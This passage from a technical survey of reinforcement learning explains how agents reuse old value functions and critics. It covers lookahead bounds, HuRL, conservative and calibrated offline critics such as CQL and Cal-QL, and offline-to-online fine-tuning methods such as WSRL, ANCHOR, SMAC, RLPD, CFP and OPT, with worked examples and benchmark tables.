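The bound is different for an agent that replans after every step, like the truck controller. Looking k steps ahead is equivalent to making k − 1 full sweeps over the old values and then looking one step ahead. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the loss is at most 2γᵏε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the two bounds are as follows.

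| Steps k | Loss when completing each plan | Loss when replanning every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 18ε | at most 18ε |
| 5 | at most 2.9ε | at most 11.8ε |
| 10 | at most 1.1ε | at most 7.0ε |

These bounds describe worst cases, so replanning can still do better despite its higher bound. In the task with good and bad states, an agent that plans two steps ahead plans to move to a good state and then, mistakenly, to a bad one. If it completes each plan, it makes a mistake on every second step and loses 4.3 in total. If it replans after each step, it never takes the mistaken second step and loses nothing.

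To test THOR, Sun and colleagues trained an expert, recorded its behaviour and fitted a value function to the recordings. They then froze the value function and used it, without the expert, to train new agents, with 25 random seeds per setting. On four simulated control tasks with continuous actions, agents that looked one step ahead learned very little. The value function came from the expert's runs, which cover only a small part of what a new agent may encounter. Agents needed to look ahead about 20% to 30% of the full task length to perform well.

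The old values were more reliable on simpler tasks. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, looking one step ahead gave good average results. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upwards, longer horizons did much better. When the time limit was 200 steps, agents with k = 50 or 100 clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning, which rarely found the reward by chance. Shaping also helped on the continuous tasks when k was the full task length, which is consistent with its role as a better starting point.

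### HuRL

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that reduces the agent's reliance on the old values gradually. HuRL takes a frozen value function h, which they call a heuristic, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. It trains the agent with a changed reward and a lower discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), new discount factor = λγ.

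At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the discount factor is 0 and the reward is r + γh(s′), so the task becomes a contextual bandit problem, in which the agent only has to maximize the immediate reward in each state. During training λ normally rises, which lengthens the agent's horizon and reduces the weight of the old values.

The extra reward (1 − λ)γh(s′) is the bonus (γ_old − g)Φ(s′) from the mismatch calculation, with g = λγ. HuRL is therefore equivalent to keeping the full discount factor in the shaping term while lowering the agent's own. Cheng and colleagues leave out the part of the shaping term that cannot affect the best policy. The practical advantage is that values stay in the same range as in the original task, while ordinary shaping can shift them a long way.

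The learning algorithm also has to find a good action for every state the agent visits. At λ = 0, an algorithm that maximises only the return from the starting state would learn a good first action and nothing else. Q-learning avoids this because it looks for the best action in each state in its data.

In the take-or-wait task with an unchanged reward, waiting is worth 8.1 at every λ, because an exact heuristic replaces exactly what the shorter horizon leaves out. If the reward at s2 has fallen from 10 to 1, the agent values waiting at 8.1 − 7.29λ². This drops below 1 only when λ exceeds 0.987, an effective horizon of about nine steps. A plan with a hard limit of three steps was enough to find the same error, but HuRL needs a longer horizon because it adds a little of the old value at every step, including the outdated values of s1 and s2.

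### Which old values help

A value function can be a good guide even if the policy behind it was bad. Cheng and colleagues show this with a chain of ten states. The agent starts in state 3, with a reward of 0.1 nearby on the left. Going right first brings a penalty of 0.2 and a reward only later, but it is the better choice at γ = 0.9. An agent that uses γ = 0.45 and no heuristic goes left.

"Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning" then compares two heuristics, the value function of the short-sighted policy that goes left and that of a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values rise towards the right, as the optimal values do. With the random policy's values, HuRL found the best policy even at λ = 0.5 and below. With the short-sighted policy's values, it failed at λ = 0.5, though it is guaranteed to succeed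 as λ approaches 1.

A short-sighted policy never collects the distant rewards, so its values don't reflect them, while a random policy reaches them now and then. A short-sighted agent's critic may therefore be worse to reuse than the critic of an agent with no skill at all. The ranking of states matters more than the size of the values. Adding the same constant to the heuristic in every state, including terminal states, has no effect.

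Overestimates and underestimates in the heuristic have different effects. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic h improvable if, in every state, the best action's r + γh(s′) is at least h(s), so looking one step ahead never shows that h(s) is too high. The correct value function of any policy has this property. The old take-or-wait values lose it when the reward at s2 falls to 1, because h(s2) is still 10 and the only action there gives 1.

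With an improvable heuristic, the remaining loss depends only on how far h underestimates the values of states along the best path. Offline algorithms that are pessimistic about unfamiliar actions tend to produce such heuristics if their data cover that path. Pessimism alone is not enough, because a heuristic of zero everywhere is improvable when rewards are never negative, but makes the agent completely myopic at λ = 0.

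In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) recommend potentials that are too high rather than too low. They consider old data from demonstrators who could see something that the new agent cannot. In their example, a walking robot is better off stable, with an optimal value of 5.5, than unstable, with an optimal value of 5.0. A competent demonstrator who knows in advance which step size the robot needs does equally well in both states, so the data give both a value of 10. Data from an incompetent demonstrator give −42 for stable and −23 for unstable. A potential based on the incompetent demonstrator's data would penalise the robot for becoming stable, and more data from that demonstrator would not correct this.

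Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the optimal value of each state. They weight the data for each action by how often the demonstrator chose it, and give the remaining weight to the highest possible reward followed by the best possible next state. With several datasets, they use the lowest of the resulting bounds. They prove that an algorithm with suitable exploration can learn faster with these bounds as potentials.

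The two recommendations suit different horizons. With full-length shaping, the potential acts as a starting value, so the agent tries an overrated state, gets less reward than predicted and moves on, but it may not explore an underrated one. With a short horizon, the shortfall may never appear within the steps the agent counts, so the frozen overestimate continues to attract it.

### HuRL on simulated robots and video games

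Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL with SAC on five simulated robot tasks, using 30 random seeds. For four of the tasks, they saved 50 policies from different stages of an earlier training run, collected about 500,000 transitions with them, and trained a network to predict the returns. They then froze this network and used it as the heuristic. On these four tasks, every agent except one plain SAC baseline started with an actor trained to imitate the data. For the fifth task, in which an arm has to reach a target, they wrote the heuristic by hand, based on the distance to the target.

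The best settings made the horizon much shorter, and on three tasks they kept it short until the end. The effective horizons below follow from the published discount factors and values of λ.

| Task | Original horizon (steps) | HuRL at the start | HuRL at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Swimmer | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Humanoid | 100 | 9 | 100 |
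| Reaching a target | 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

HuRL learned faster than SAC on all five tasks, although the gain on HalfCheetah was small and its final policy on Swimmer may have been worse. Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the clearest case of long-term dependence on old values. The agent optimised a horizon of about 20 steps throughout training and relied on the frozen heuristic for everything beyond that. Performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98, so the short horizon was part of the benefit.

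Shortening the horizon without using old values did not help. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the heuristic with zero but kept a schedule for λ, the agents did no better than SAC with the same imitated actor. Ordinary shaping with the full discount factor did worse than plain SAC. They suggest this was because shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and did not lead the algorithm to use a shorter horizon.

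The second test used PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The agents saw only images, started with untrained actors and used the same settings in every game. HuRL improved learning in half of the games and matched PPO in most of the others. The heuristics came from policies saved during an earlier PPO run of 8 million steps per game, the same length as the test runs. The comparison therefore shows how much an old value function helps an engineer who already has the earlier policies, and it doesn't count the training those policies required.

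## Carrying a critic from a fixed dataset into live interaction

In offline-to-online training, the agent keeps training its old critic on experience that it collects itself. Performance often collapses as soon as this live training begins, even though the new experience should let the agent correct any error in the inherited values. Much of the collapse occurs because many offline algorithms train their critics to underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions.

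### Why offline critics are pessimistic

The Bellman target for a stored transition uses the estimated value of a next action chosen by the policy being trained. If the dataset doesn't contain that action, the critic has to extrapolate its value. Training shifts the policy toward actions with high estimated values, so it tends to select actions that the critic overestimates. Bootstrapping spreads these errors to other states, and an offline agent cannot correct them by trying the actions.

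Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called CQL, which adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

loss = α · ( average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the dataset's actions ) + ½ · average of ( Q(s, a) − target )²

All three averages use states from the dataset. Minimising the loss lowers the values of actions that the current policy would choose, through the first average, and raises the values of actions in the data, through the second, which has a minus sign. The coefficient α (alpha) sets the strength of this penalty. The last term is the ordinary squared temporal-difference error.

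In a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 ),

where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action and β is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose that the old logs of the take-or-wait task contain "wait" 95% of the time and "take" 5%, while the policy in training chooses each half the time. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the value of waiting becomes 8.1 + 0.5 = 8.6, and the value of taking becomes 1 − 9 = −8.

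The value of waiting is now slightly too high, but the policy's average value is 0.3, far below the correct 4.55. This matches what Kumar and colleagues prove. With a large enough α, the first average alone would make every value a lower bound. Adding the second makes the critic less pessimistic, but then only the policy's average value is guaranteed to be a lower bound.

The penalty disappears when the policy matches the data, because the two averages cancel. But if the policy picks an action that never appears in the data, no squared error counteracts the penalty, and that action's value can keep falling. In a neural network, shared weights can then lower the values of neighbouring actions too.

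### The drop at the switch

A critic that underestimates every value by the same amount would do no immediate harm, because the ranking of actions stays the same. Problems start when new experience corrects some values before others.

Suppose offline training has left the take-or-wait agent with values of 0.5 for waiting, 0.2 for taking, 0.6 for s1 and 0.7 for s2. The agent waits once. With η = 1 and updates in the order of its visits, Q(wait) becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, V(s1) becomes 0.63 and V(s2) becomes 10. The agent then tries "take" to explore, and Q(take) rises to 1, its correct value. Taking now looks better than waiting, even though the agent has just received the reward of 10 by waiting. Q(wait) reaches 8.1 only after two more updates, one of s1 and then one of s0. Any agent that keeps learning can pass over an undervalued action, but a pessimistic critic undervalues good actions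 systematically, and the values of actions with delayed rewards take longest to correct.

*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a simulated robot that learns from images to pick up an object and place it in a bowl. After offline training with CQL, the critic's values were far below the true returns. When live training began, the values jumped and performance dropped. Performance recovered over the same period that the values moved to the right range. The agent therefore used much of its new experience to relearn what the old policy could already do.

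### Calibrated values

Cal-QL, the method that Nakamoto and colleagues propose, limits how far the penalty can push values down. It uses a reference policy μ, normally whichever policy collected the data. A critic is calibrated with respect to μ if, in every state of the dataset,

average of Q(s, a) over the learned policy's actions ≥ V^μ(s),

where V^μ(s) is the true value of following the reference policy from s. An ideal critic would be both conservative and calibrated, so its average value would lie between the reference policy's true value and the learned policy's true value.

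The change to CQL takes one line of code. In the first average of the penalty, Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) with

max( Q(s, a), V^μ(s) ).

When Q(s, a) falls below V^μ(s), the maximum of the two no longer depends on Q, so the penalty stops pushing Q down. The returns that followed each state in the data give an estimate of V^μ(s) without bootstrapping. Fitting a neural network to those returns, instead of using them directly, hardly changed results on the kitchen tasks.

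In the take-or-wait logs, the reference policy waits 95% of the time, so V^μ(s0) is 0.95 × 8.1 + 0.05 × 1, or about 7.7. A calibrated critic gives the learned policy at least that value, so when the agent finds that "take" earns 1, taking cannot look better than the learned policy. Calibration protects the agent from actions that are worse than the reference policy, but an action that is better than the reference policy and worse than the learned one could still mislead it.

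The theoretical argument for combining pessimism with calibration splits the agent's loss compared with the best policy into two parts:

V\*(s0) − V^π(s0) = [ V\*(s0) − max Q(s0, a) ] + [ max Q(s0, a) − V^π(s0) ].

The first bracket is large when the critic's values are too low, and the second is large when they are too high. Calibration limits the first bracket, and pessimism limits the second.

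Nakamoto and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated tasks. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm must complete four subtasks, and in the Adroit tasks, a five-fingered hand manipulates a pen, a door or a ball. The scores below, out of 100, are from before and after live training. IQL is an offline algorithm that evaluates only actions found in the data.

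| Task | CQL | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, varied data | 25 → 87 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 |
| Kitchen, incomplete demonstrations | 56 → 50 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 |
| Turning a pen | 55 → 13 | 88 → 92 | 79 → 99 |
| Picking and placing from images | 50 → 97 | 49 → 81 | 49 → 99 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 50 → 69 | 44 → 90 |

In 2023 Cal-QL had the best final score on 9 of the 11 tasks, counting ties, and the smallest cumulative shortfall during live training on 8. Its starting scores were about the same as CQL's, so the gain came from better learning after the switch to live interaction.

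The benefit of Cal-QL over CQL depends on the data's coverage. In one test, the data came from a scripted controller that always walked the robot from the same start to the same goal in a medium-sized maze. CQL's values were much too low, and its agent lost performance at the switch to live interaction and did not recover. The Cal-QL agent's performance did not drop. On a varied dataset from the same maze, the two methods performed alike, because CQL's values were already above the reference values almost everywhere.

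### What happens without the old data

Cal-QL keeps mixing the old dataset into its training batches after the switch to live interaction. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the dataset is discarded and only the actor and critic are kept. Continuing to train on a large dataset takes a lot of computation, and training on old data with a pessimistic algorithm can also limit the agent's improvement. On three tasks, Cal-QL with its old data learned more slowly than RLPD, an ordinary online learner that starts from scratch with the dataset in its buffer.

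Unlearning is a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the agent may recover, whereas forgetting destroys what the agent had learned so thoroughly that recovery becomes nearly impossible. On one kitchen task, CQL and IQL both showed forgetting when fine-tuned without the offline data: their success rates fell to nearly 0% and stayed there. Cal-QL's performance dropped and recovered, but then it struggled to improve on its offline performance.

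To find the cause, the team fine-tuned Cal-QL while drawing 25%, 10%, 5% or none of each batch from the old dataset. The less old data the batches contained, the more the critic lost its fit to that data, as measured by temporal-difference error. Its error on the new data stayed small in every case.

Temporal-difference error only measures whether value estimates agree with targets built from other estimates, so it can be small even when the values are wrong. In this experiment, the values on the new data were also falling. Zhou and colleagues describe a "downward spiral" that starts when the agent's first live episodes take it slightly outside the old data, where offline training has pushed values down. The target for a new transition includes one of these low values. If that value is 30 too low and γ is 0.99, the target is 29.7 too low, and the update lowers a value that may have been correct.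 The lowered value then enters further targets.

When values are stored in a table, bootstrapping alone spreads this pessimism without increasing the largest error. A penalty that stays active after the switch to live interaction adds to the pessimism, and the underestimates then build up over long horizons just as overestimates do. Including old data in the batches would counteract the decline by still supplying transitions with familiar next actions and known rewards. Without that data, the actor may have lost its old behaviour by the time the critic recovers.

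### Five thousand steps with the old policy

The remedy is called WSRL, for warm-start reinforcement learning. (Wexler and colleagues had used the same abbreviation for copying a trained actor into a new agent.) The agent starts with the old actor and critic and an empty replay buffer. The old policy first collects 5,000 steps of experience while neither network trains. The agent then switches to ordinary online learning with SAC, without any penalty for unfamiliar actions.

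WSRL trains ten critics, updating them four times and the actor once per step of interaction. The target normally uses the lower estimate from two randomly chosen critics, which limits overestimation. In AntMaze, using the highest of the ten estimates worked better, perhaps because finding a distant goal requires more optimism.

The warm-up works because the frozen policy visits states and chooses actions similar to those in the old data. The inherited values are less pessimistic for these states and actions, so the first targets are more accurate. Without the warm-up, WSRL performed worse or varied much more from run to run. Filling the buffer with random actions barely helped, which suggests that the warm-up data do more than prevent early overfitting. Using the same number of transitions from the old dataset also worked less well than collecting new ones with the frozen policy. A warm-up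 of 1,000 steps sometimes led to unstable training, and one of 20,000 steps slowed learning on one kitchen task.

On seven tasks, without access to the old data, WSRL clearly outperformed CQL, IQL and Cal-QL. It learned about as fast as methods that kept the data, or faster. Replacing SAC with Cal-QL after the same warm-up made learning much slower. Pessimistic value estimates are useful while the agent cannot test them, but they hinder learning once it can.

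However, ending the pessimism is not enough by itself. In earlier tests by Nakamoto and colleagues, the average score of agents trained with CQL fell from 42 to 29 when they continued with SAC on mixed data. That version of SAC lacked WSRL's warm-up and ten critics.

WSRL still unlearns after the warm-up, when its success rate dips, but it recovers faster than CQL or Cal-QL. Freezing the actor for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic adjusted only postponed the dip. Zhou and colleagues argue that without the old data, no method can rule out such dips on every task, because a tiny change in the policy can turn success into failure when rewards depend sharply on the exact action.

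They therefore also measured how far the new policy had moved from the old one. It had moved far in states from the old dataset but stayed close in states the agent now visited. Because a maze dataset may cover almost every location while fine-tuning involves only one goal, much of what the agent loses is irrelevant to its new task.

### What the old critic contributes

WSRL reuses both the old actor and the old critic, and ablations show that their importance differs between tasks. Starting from the old actor was crucial for fast learning in the kitchen tasks. Starting from the old critic sped up learning in AntMaze but helped little in some other domains. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the AntMaze data have much broader coverage, which produces a better critic.

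The algorithm that produced the critic mattered less. On three kitchen tasks, WSRL did about equally well with critics from CQL, IQL and Cal-QL, though Cal-QL had a small advantage on one. The warm-up and frequent updates apparently corrected the scale of the values, so calibrating them beforehand was less important than it had been in 2023.

Starting with a new critic is also risky because it can overvalue untried actions, as it did in robotics experiments by Wexler and colleagues. Their agents took around 500,000 steps to return to their original performance, and the drop was less severe when they also inherited the old critic or replay buffer. Those old critics were trained online, so they had not learned CQL's pessimism. Some newer work, such as *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), argues for discarding offline critics altogether.

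### Keeping the actor close to its old behaviour

Later tests found the warm-up less reliable. *OGPO* (2026), which fine-tunes generative policies for robots, calls the initial dip pervasive and reports anecdotally that neither earlier warm-start methods nor pessimistic critic updates were enough to prevent it. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedies systematically, without old data, by varying the length of the warm-up, the number of updates per step and the strength of Cal-QL's penalty. None of these changes prevented an early collapse across all tasks.

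A further experiment tested whether rapid changes in the critic cause the collapse. A penalty on departures from the old critic made its values change more slowly, but the success rate still collapsed. This suggests that stabilising the critic is not enough to prevent the collapse, although it doesn't rule out critic errors as one of the causes.

ANCHOR therefore restrains the actor. It subtracts from the actor's objective a penalty for differing from the old policy, and reduces the weight of this penalty from b to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. While the weight is b, the ideal policy is proportional to

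π_old(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a) / b ).

An action that the old policy chose 100 times less often than another must have a value 4.6b higher to become equally likely. This makes an isolated error in the critic less likely to lead the actor to actions the old policy rarely chose. On the two kitchen tasks, ANCHOR also keeps a weak form of the CQL penalty.

The table shows average success rates over six tasks, with five random seeds each. The early drop is the fall, in percentage points, from the starting rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

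| Method | At the start | Early drop | After 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 41% | 39 | 62% |
| Cal-QL | 44% | 35 | 69% |
| WSRL | 45% | 37 | 84% |
| ANCHOR | 46% | 12 | 96% |

WSRL's early drop was as large as Cal-QL's, but its final performance was much better, which fits the distinction between unlearning and forgetting. The drops also varied greatly between tasks. On one kitchen task, WSRL lost 68 points and ANCHOR lost 6, while in one maze WSRL lost slightly less than ANCHOR. The comparison somewhat favours ANCHOR, because Cho and colleagues chose the strength and duration of its penalty separately for each task.

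The method helps only if the old policy is worth preserving. When the old policy started with a low success rate, the penalty had less effect on the early drop. In a larger maze where exploration is harder, ANCHOR finished below its starting performance even though the penalty stayed on throughout live training.

### Shaping the critic's slopes

An actor in SAC learns by shifting its actions in the direction that increases the critic's value, so its updates depend on the slope of Q with respect to the action. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) trains the offline critic so that this slope suits later training with SAC.

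SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in the policy. At the optimum, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus. Taking the logarithm and then the slope with respect to the action gives

slope of log π\*(a|s) = (1/τ) · slope of Q\*(s, a).

In other words, the critic's values rise in the same direction as the probability of an action. SMAC estimates the left side from the offline data using a diffusion model, a type of generative network, which it guides towards actions from successful episodes. It then adds a penalty to the critic's loss for the squared difference between the critic's slope and the scaled estimate. Near unfamiliar actions, the values rise towards actions in the data, whereas CQL simply lowers the values of unfamiliar actions.

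With SMAC, performance did not drop at the switch to SAC in any of six tasks. It also did not drop at a switch to TD3, a related algorithm without the randomness bonus. In four tasks, cumulative shortfall after the switch to SAC was 34% to 58% lower than with the best competing method. These agents began with 5,000 steps from the old policy, as in WSRL, but half of every later batch came from the old dataset. The results therefore do not show that SMAC avoids a drop without the old data.

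de Lara and Shkurti explain the usual drop in terms of the network's weights. They took the weights before and after live training and measured the reward of policies along the straight line between them. On a kitchen task and a door-opening task, this line crossed a region of low reward for every method except SMAC. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, so this is only indirect evidence that the agent has to pass through such a region. The pattern did match the drops that they observed in training.

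Larger datasets did not stop the competing methods from losing performance when live training began. In two environments, these methods trained on increasing amounts of data from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when the data were sufficient for learning an optimal policy offline, live training quickly undid what the methods had learned. In a separate test with over 10 million samples of door opening, all the methods performed well before the switch to live training. After the switch, SMAC improved immediately, while the performance of the others could still drop sharply.

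The agent changed to SAC after the switch here, but it kept the same pessimistic algorithm in the earlier test, where varied data made Cal-QL's correction unnecessary. That difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict, since more data can make the old values more accurate without making the critic suitable for a different learning algorithm. On a kitchen task, de Lara and Shkurti found that IQL and Cal-QL also avoided the sharp drop if training continued with the same algorithm, though they then improved much more slowly than SMAC followed by SAC.

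## Whether to keep the old critic or train a new one

Cal-QL, WSRL and SMAC are meant to make an old critic usable in live training. An engineer who still has the old actor or the old dataset can instead discard the critic and train a new one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this option on simulated robots, with conflicting results on how useful the old critic is.

### RLPD

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that an agent can gain a lot from old data without reusing the old actor or critics. Their method, RLPD, starts with a randomly initialized actor and critics. It draws half of every training batch from the old dataset and half from the agent's own experience.

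SAC with the same mixture of data did poorly, because the critic's values for untried actions could grow without limit. RLPD prevents this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size. The critic's output is the product of these signals and the weights w of its last layer, so

|Q(s, a)| ≤ c · ‖w‖

for some constant c and for every action, including actions that never appear in the data. This limits overestimates without pushing down the values of unfamiliar actions, as CQL's penalty does. RLPD also trains a large ensemble of critics and updates them many times per step, so that rewards in the old data spread quickly to earlier states. On some benchmarks it outperformed earlier methods by a factor of 2.5, and several of those methods had pretrained their critics.

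### One policy with two critics

RLPD discards the old actor as well as the old critic, so we can't tell from its success what the critic alone contributes. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (July 2026), Dong, Polonsky, Sadigh and Finn isolated the critic by fine-tuning the same pretrained policy twice, once with a critic trained on the old data and once with a randomly initialized critic.

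All six tasks use a simulated robot arm. Three come from the benchmark Robomimic (lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a square peg). The other three come from OGBench, where the arm stacks cubes, operates drawers and windows, or solves a puzzle by pressing buttons. The old data were sets of 10 to 100 demonstrations, and they also made up half of every batch during live training. The fine-tuning algorithm, EXPO, draws several actions from the old policy, makes a slightly altered copy of each, and chooses the candidate with the highest Q-value.

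The pretrained critic brought little or no lasting benefit. On some tasks it sped up early learning, but the randomly initialized critic caught up, and on several tasks the pretrained critic slowed learning. The result was the same with 20 updates per step instead of one, both for EXPO and for RLPD with a pretrained policy. Each setting had only three random seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

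### The values of the old policy

Dong and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch. A critic trained on old data learns the value of actions assuming the old policy is followed afterwards, but fine-tuning needs their value under the policy that fine-tuning eventually reaches.

The take-or-wait task can show the difference if s1 has a second action, "stop", which ends the episode with no reward. Suppose the old policy stops nine times out of ten. At γ = 0.9, V(s1) is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and Q(wait) is 0.81, so taking the reward of 1 looks better. These values are correct for the old policy, but waiting is worth 8.1 under a policy that always goes on to s2.

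To measure the mismatch, Dong and colleagues trained agents that solved each task almost every time. They counted how often a critic gave these agents' actions higher values than the old policy's actions, a measure they call preference accuracy. As a best case, they trained a policy to nearly 100% success and fitted a critic to it until the values settled. Even this critic ranked actions slightly differently from critics trained online. A mismatch that small may not fully explain why pretraining failed to help.

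In the example, one update would correct the old value of waiting. The old critic already values going on at 9 and stopping at 0, so a target that uses the better action gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Dong and colleagues tried three ways to make such improvements before live training. They trained EXPO's alterations offline, trained a second policy to maximise Q-values while staying close to the data, and shifted the old policy's actions directly towards higher values. None raised preference accuracy or final performance.

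A likely reason is that the critic gave every action in a state nearly the same value. If a policy chooses nearly the same action whenever it visits a state, its data contain no information about the alternatives, and Q(s, a) becomes almost equal to V(s) for every action. Dong and colleagues found this pattern in critics trained on data from a single policy. Like a shaping reward based on V, such a critic raises the values of all actions in a state equally, so it doesn't help the actor choose between them.

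The paper's method, IPE, therefore collects more varied data. It trains several extra policies on the same demonstrations, for example with different random seeds, and runs each one in the environment. The new agent starts with all this experience in its replay buffer. On average, IPE performed 1.26 times as well as fine-tuning with a pretrained critic. Performance generally rose with the number of policies, even when the total number of episodes stayed the same. But IPE needs 20 to 200 extra episodes of interaction, depending on the task, so its success doesn't show that the old data alone could have produced a better critic.

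An earlier experiment suggests that pessimism and narrow data can matter more than the mismatch. In *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired a policy that scored 48 controlling a simulated running robot with four critics. One came from offline training with Cal-QL, and the other three were saved from an ordinary SAC run when its policy scored 12, 42 and 52.

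Agents improved faster and reached higher final scores with each of the three SAC critics than with the Cal-QL critic. This was true even of the critic from the agent that scored 12, which had learned the values of a much worse policy. If this mismatch were the main problem, that critic should have done worst. The mismatch did cause an initial drop in score, but the agent soon recovered and overtook the one with the Cal-QL critic. After 500,000 steps of live training, the Cal-QL critic still undervalued actions outside its offline dataset. The comparison covers only one task, and the SAC critics had the advantage of learning from live interaction.

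### Critic-Free Pretraining

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (CFP), from August 2026, proposes training no critic during the offline phase. CFP first trains an actor by imitation. It then adds a new critic and trains both networks briefly on the old dataset, usually for 10,000 updates, which takes about 30 seconds on one GPU. This warm-up uses only old data, whereas WSRL's collects new experience. Live training follows, with the old data still in the buffer. CFP therefore still trains a critic on offline data, but for about ten thousand updates instead of a million.

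The algorithms the paper tests have no explicit penalty for unfamiliar actions, but their critics can still learn low values. Many offline datasets contain mostly failed or aimless attempts, for which low values are correct.

The paper illustrates this with 16 states drawn on a 4 × 4 grid. One end state gives a reward of 12 and another gives −8. The old data come from a policy that almost always heads for the −8, while the new data come mostly from a nearly optimal policy. The old critic was trained for 500 updates on the old data. It was then trained on the new data, as was a new critic that started with random weights. The new critic's values were closer to the correct ones throughout training on the new data.

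The test's design makes this outcome likely. Near the end states, an old value of about −8 has to rise by 20 to reach 12, while a new network's output near 0 has to rise by only 12. By the bound for full sweeps, the old critic needs about 17 more sweeps than the new one at the test's γ of 0.97. The test shows that reuse can hurt when old and new behaviour are nearly opposite, but most pretrained agents start with better behaviour than that.

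The tests on robot tasks are more informative. They compared conventional pretraining with CFP in four algorithms, with five random seeds each. The table gives success rates after live training, averaged over the published results for the five tasks in each OGBench domain.

| Domain | All four algorithms, old critic | All four algorithms, new critic | QC, old critic | QC, new critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
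| Two cubes | 94% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Three cubes | 53% | 64% | 62% | 70% |
| Four cubes | 59% | 62% | 73% | 72% |
| Button puzzle | 48% | 61% | 40% | 66% |
| Drawers and windows | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The results for QC are the best evidence about the critic alone. QC samples 32 short sequences of actions from its actor and carries out the one with the highest Q-value. Its actor learns only by imitation with either kind of pretraining, so only the critic differs. In the other three algorithms, the critic also influences the actor during conventional offline pretraining, so CFP changes both the actor and the critic.

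QC's average success rate over all 25 tasks rose from 75% to 81% with a new critic, but the gain was uneven. Success rose from 1% to 85% on one button puzzle and fell from 90% to 72% on one task with four cubes. Many other tasks could not show a difference because agents solved them nearly every time or almost never with either critic.

On the three Robomimic tasks, most results hardly changed. The main exceptions were on the square-peg task, where one algorithm improved from 73% to 82% and another fell from 23% to 12%. The paper suggests that a new critic helps most when the old values are badly wrong for live training, but gives no way to detect this in advance.

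Another test supports the idea of a mismatch. When the actor kept training by imitation alone during the warm-up, longer warm-ups made later learning worse, and the critic's values fell. The critic evidently became a worse starting point the longer it learned the values of the imitating policy. When the actor also learned from the critic, the length of the warm-up made little difference.

### Blending an old and a new critic

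*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the choice by using both critics. In this method, OPT, the frozen old policy first collects 25,000 steps of new experience. A new critic then trains for 50,000 updates on the old and new data together. With ψ for its weights and α for a step size, its loss is

L_old(ψ) + L_new(ψ − α∇L_old(ψ)).

The loss is the sum of the critic's error on the old data and its error on the new data after a trial step that reduces the first error. Minimising this sum favours weights for which training on the old data also improves the critic's value estimates for the new data.

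During live training, both critics keep learning, and the actor maximises

(1 − κ) · Q_old + κ · Q_new.

The new critic's weight, κ, typically rises from 0.1 to 0.9. When the two critics rank a pair of actions differently at κ = 0.1, the new critic's ranking is used only if its difference in value between the actions is more than nine times the old critic's. At κ = 0.9, the old critic's ranking is used only if its difference is more than nine times the new critic's. If the old data came from a random policy, the new critic gets most of the weight from the start, because the agent soon behaves very differently from that policy.

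OPT raised the total score of its base algorithm from 752 to 939 over nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, and from 466 to 565 over six maze datasets. The gradual handover helped in the two largest mazes, where scores were 78 and 91 with a rising κ but 59 and 75 with κ fixed at 0.5, and made little difference in smaller mazes. A new critic that skipped the preparation phase did consistently worse in the running and hopping tasks, because its random values disrupted the actor early on.

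In another test on those tasks, RLPD's total score rose from 866 to 888 when it began with an offline phase, and to 919 with OPT. The small gain from 866 to 888 may come entirely from the actor, because the offline phase trained the actor as well as the critic. It therefore may not conflict with the finding of Dong and colleagues that pretraining did not help RLPD, since both agents they compared had a pretrained actor.

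### When the actor causes the failure

Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that the actor can cause performance to collapse after the switch to live training. Their agents keep the old actor and critic but discard the old dataset. The actors are flow policies, generative networks that can represent several very different good actions for the same state.

Many offline algorithms train the policy to imitate the actions in the buffer, which keeps it close to the old data. Once those data are gone, the buffer contains only the agent's own recent actions. If the policy keeps imitating the buffer, it copies a narrow sample of its own behaviour, and its actions become less varied. The critic then receives less varied data and gradually loses the ability to distinguish high-return actions from low-return ones.

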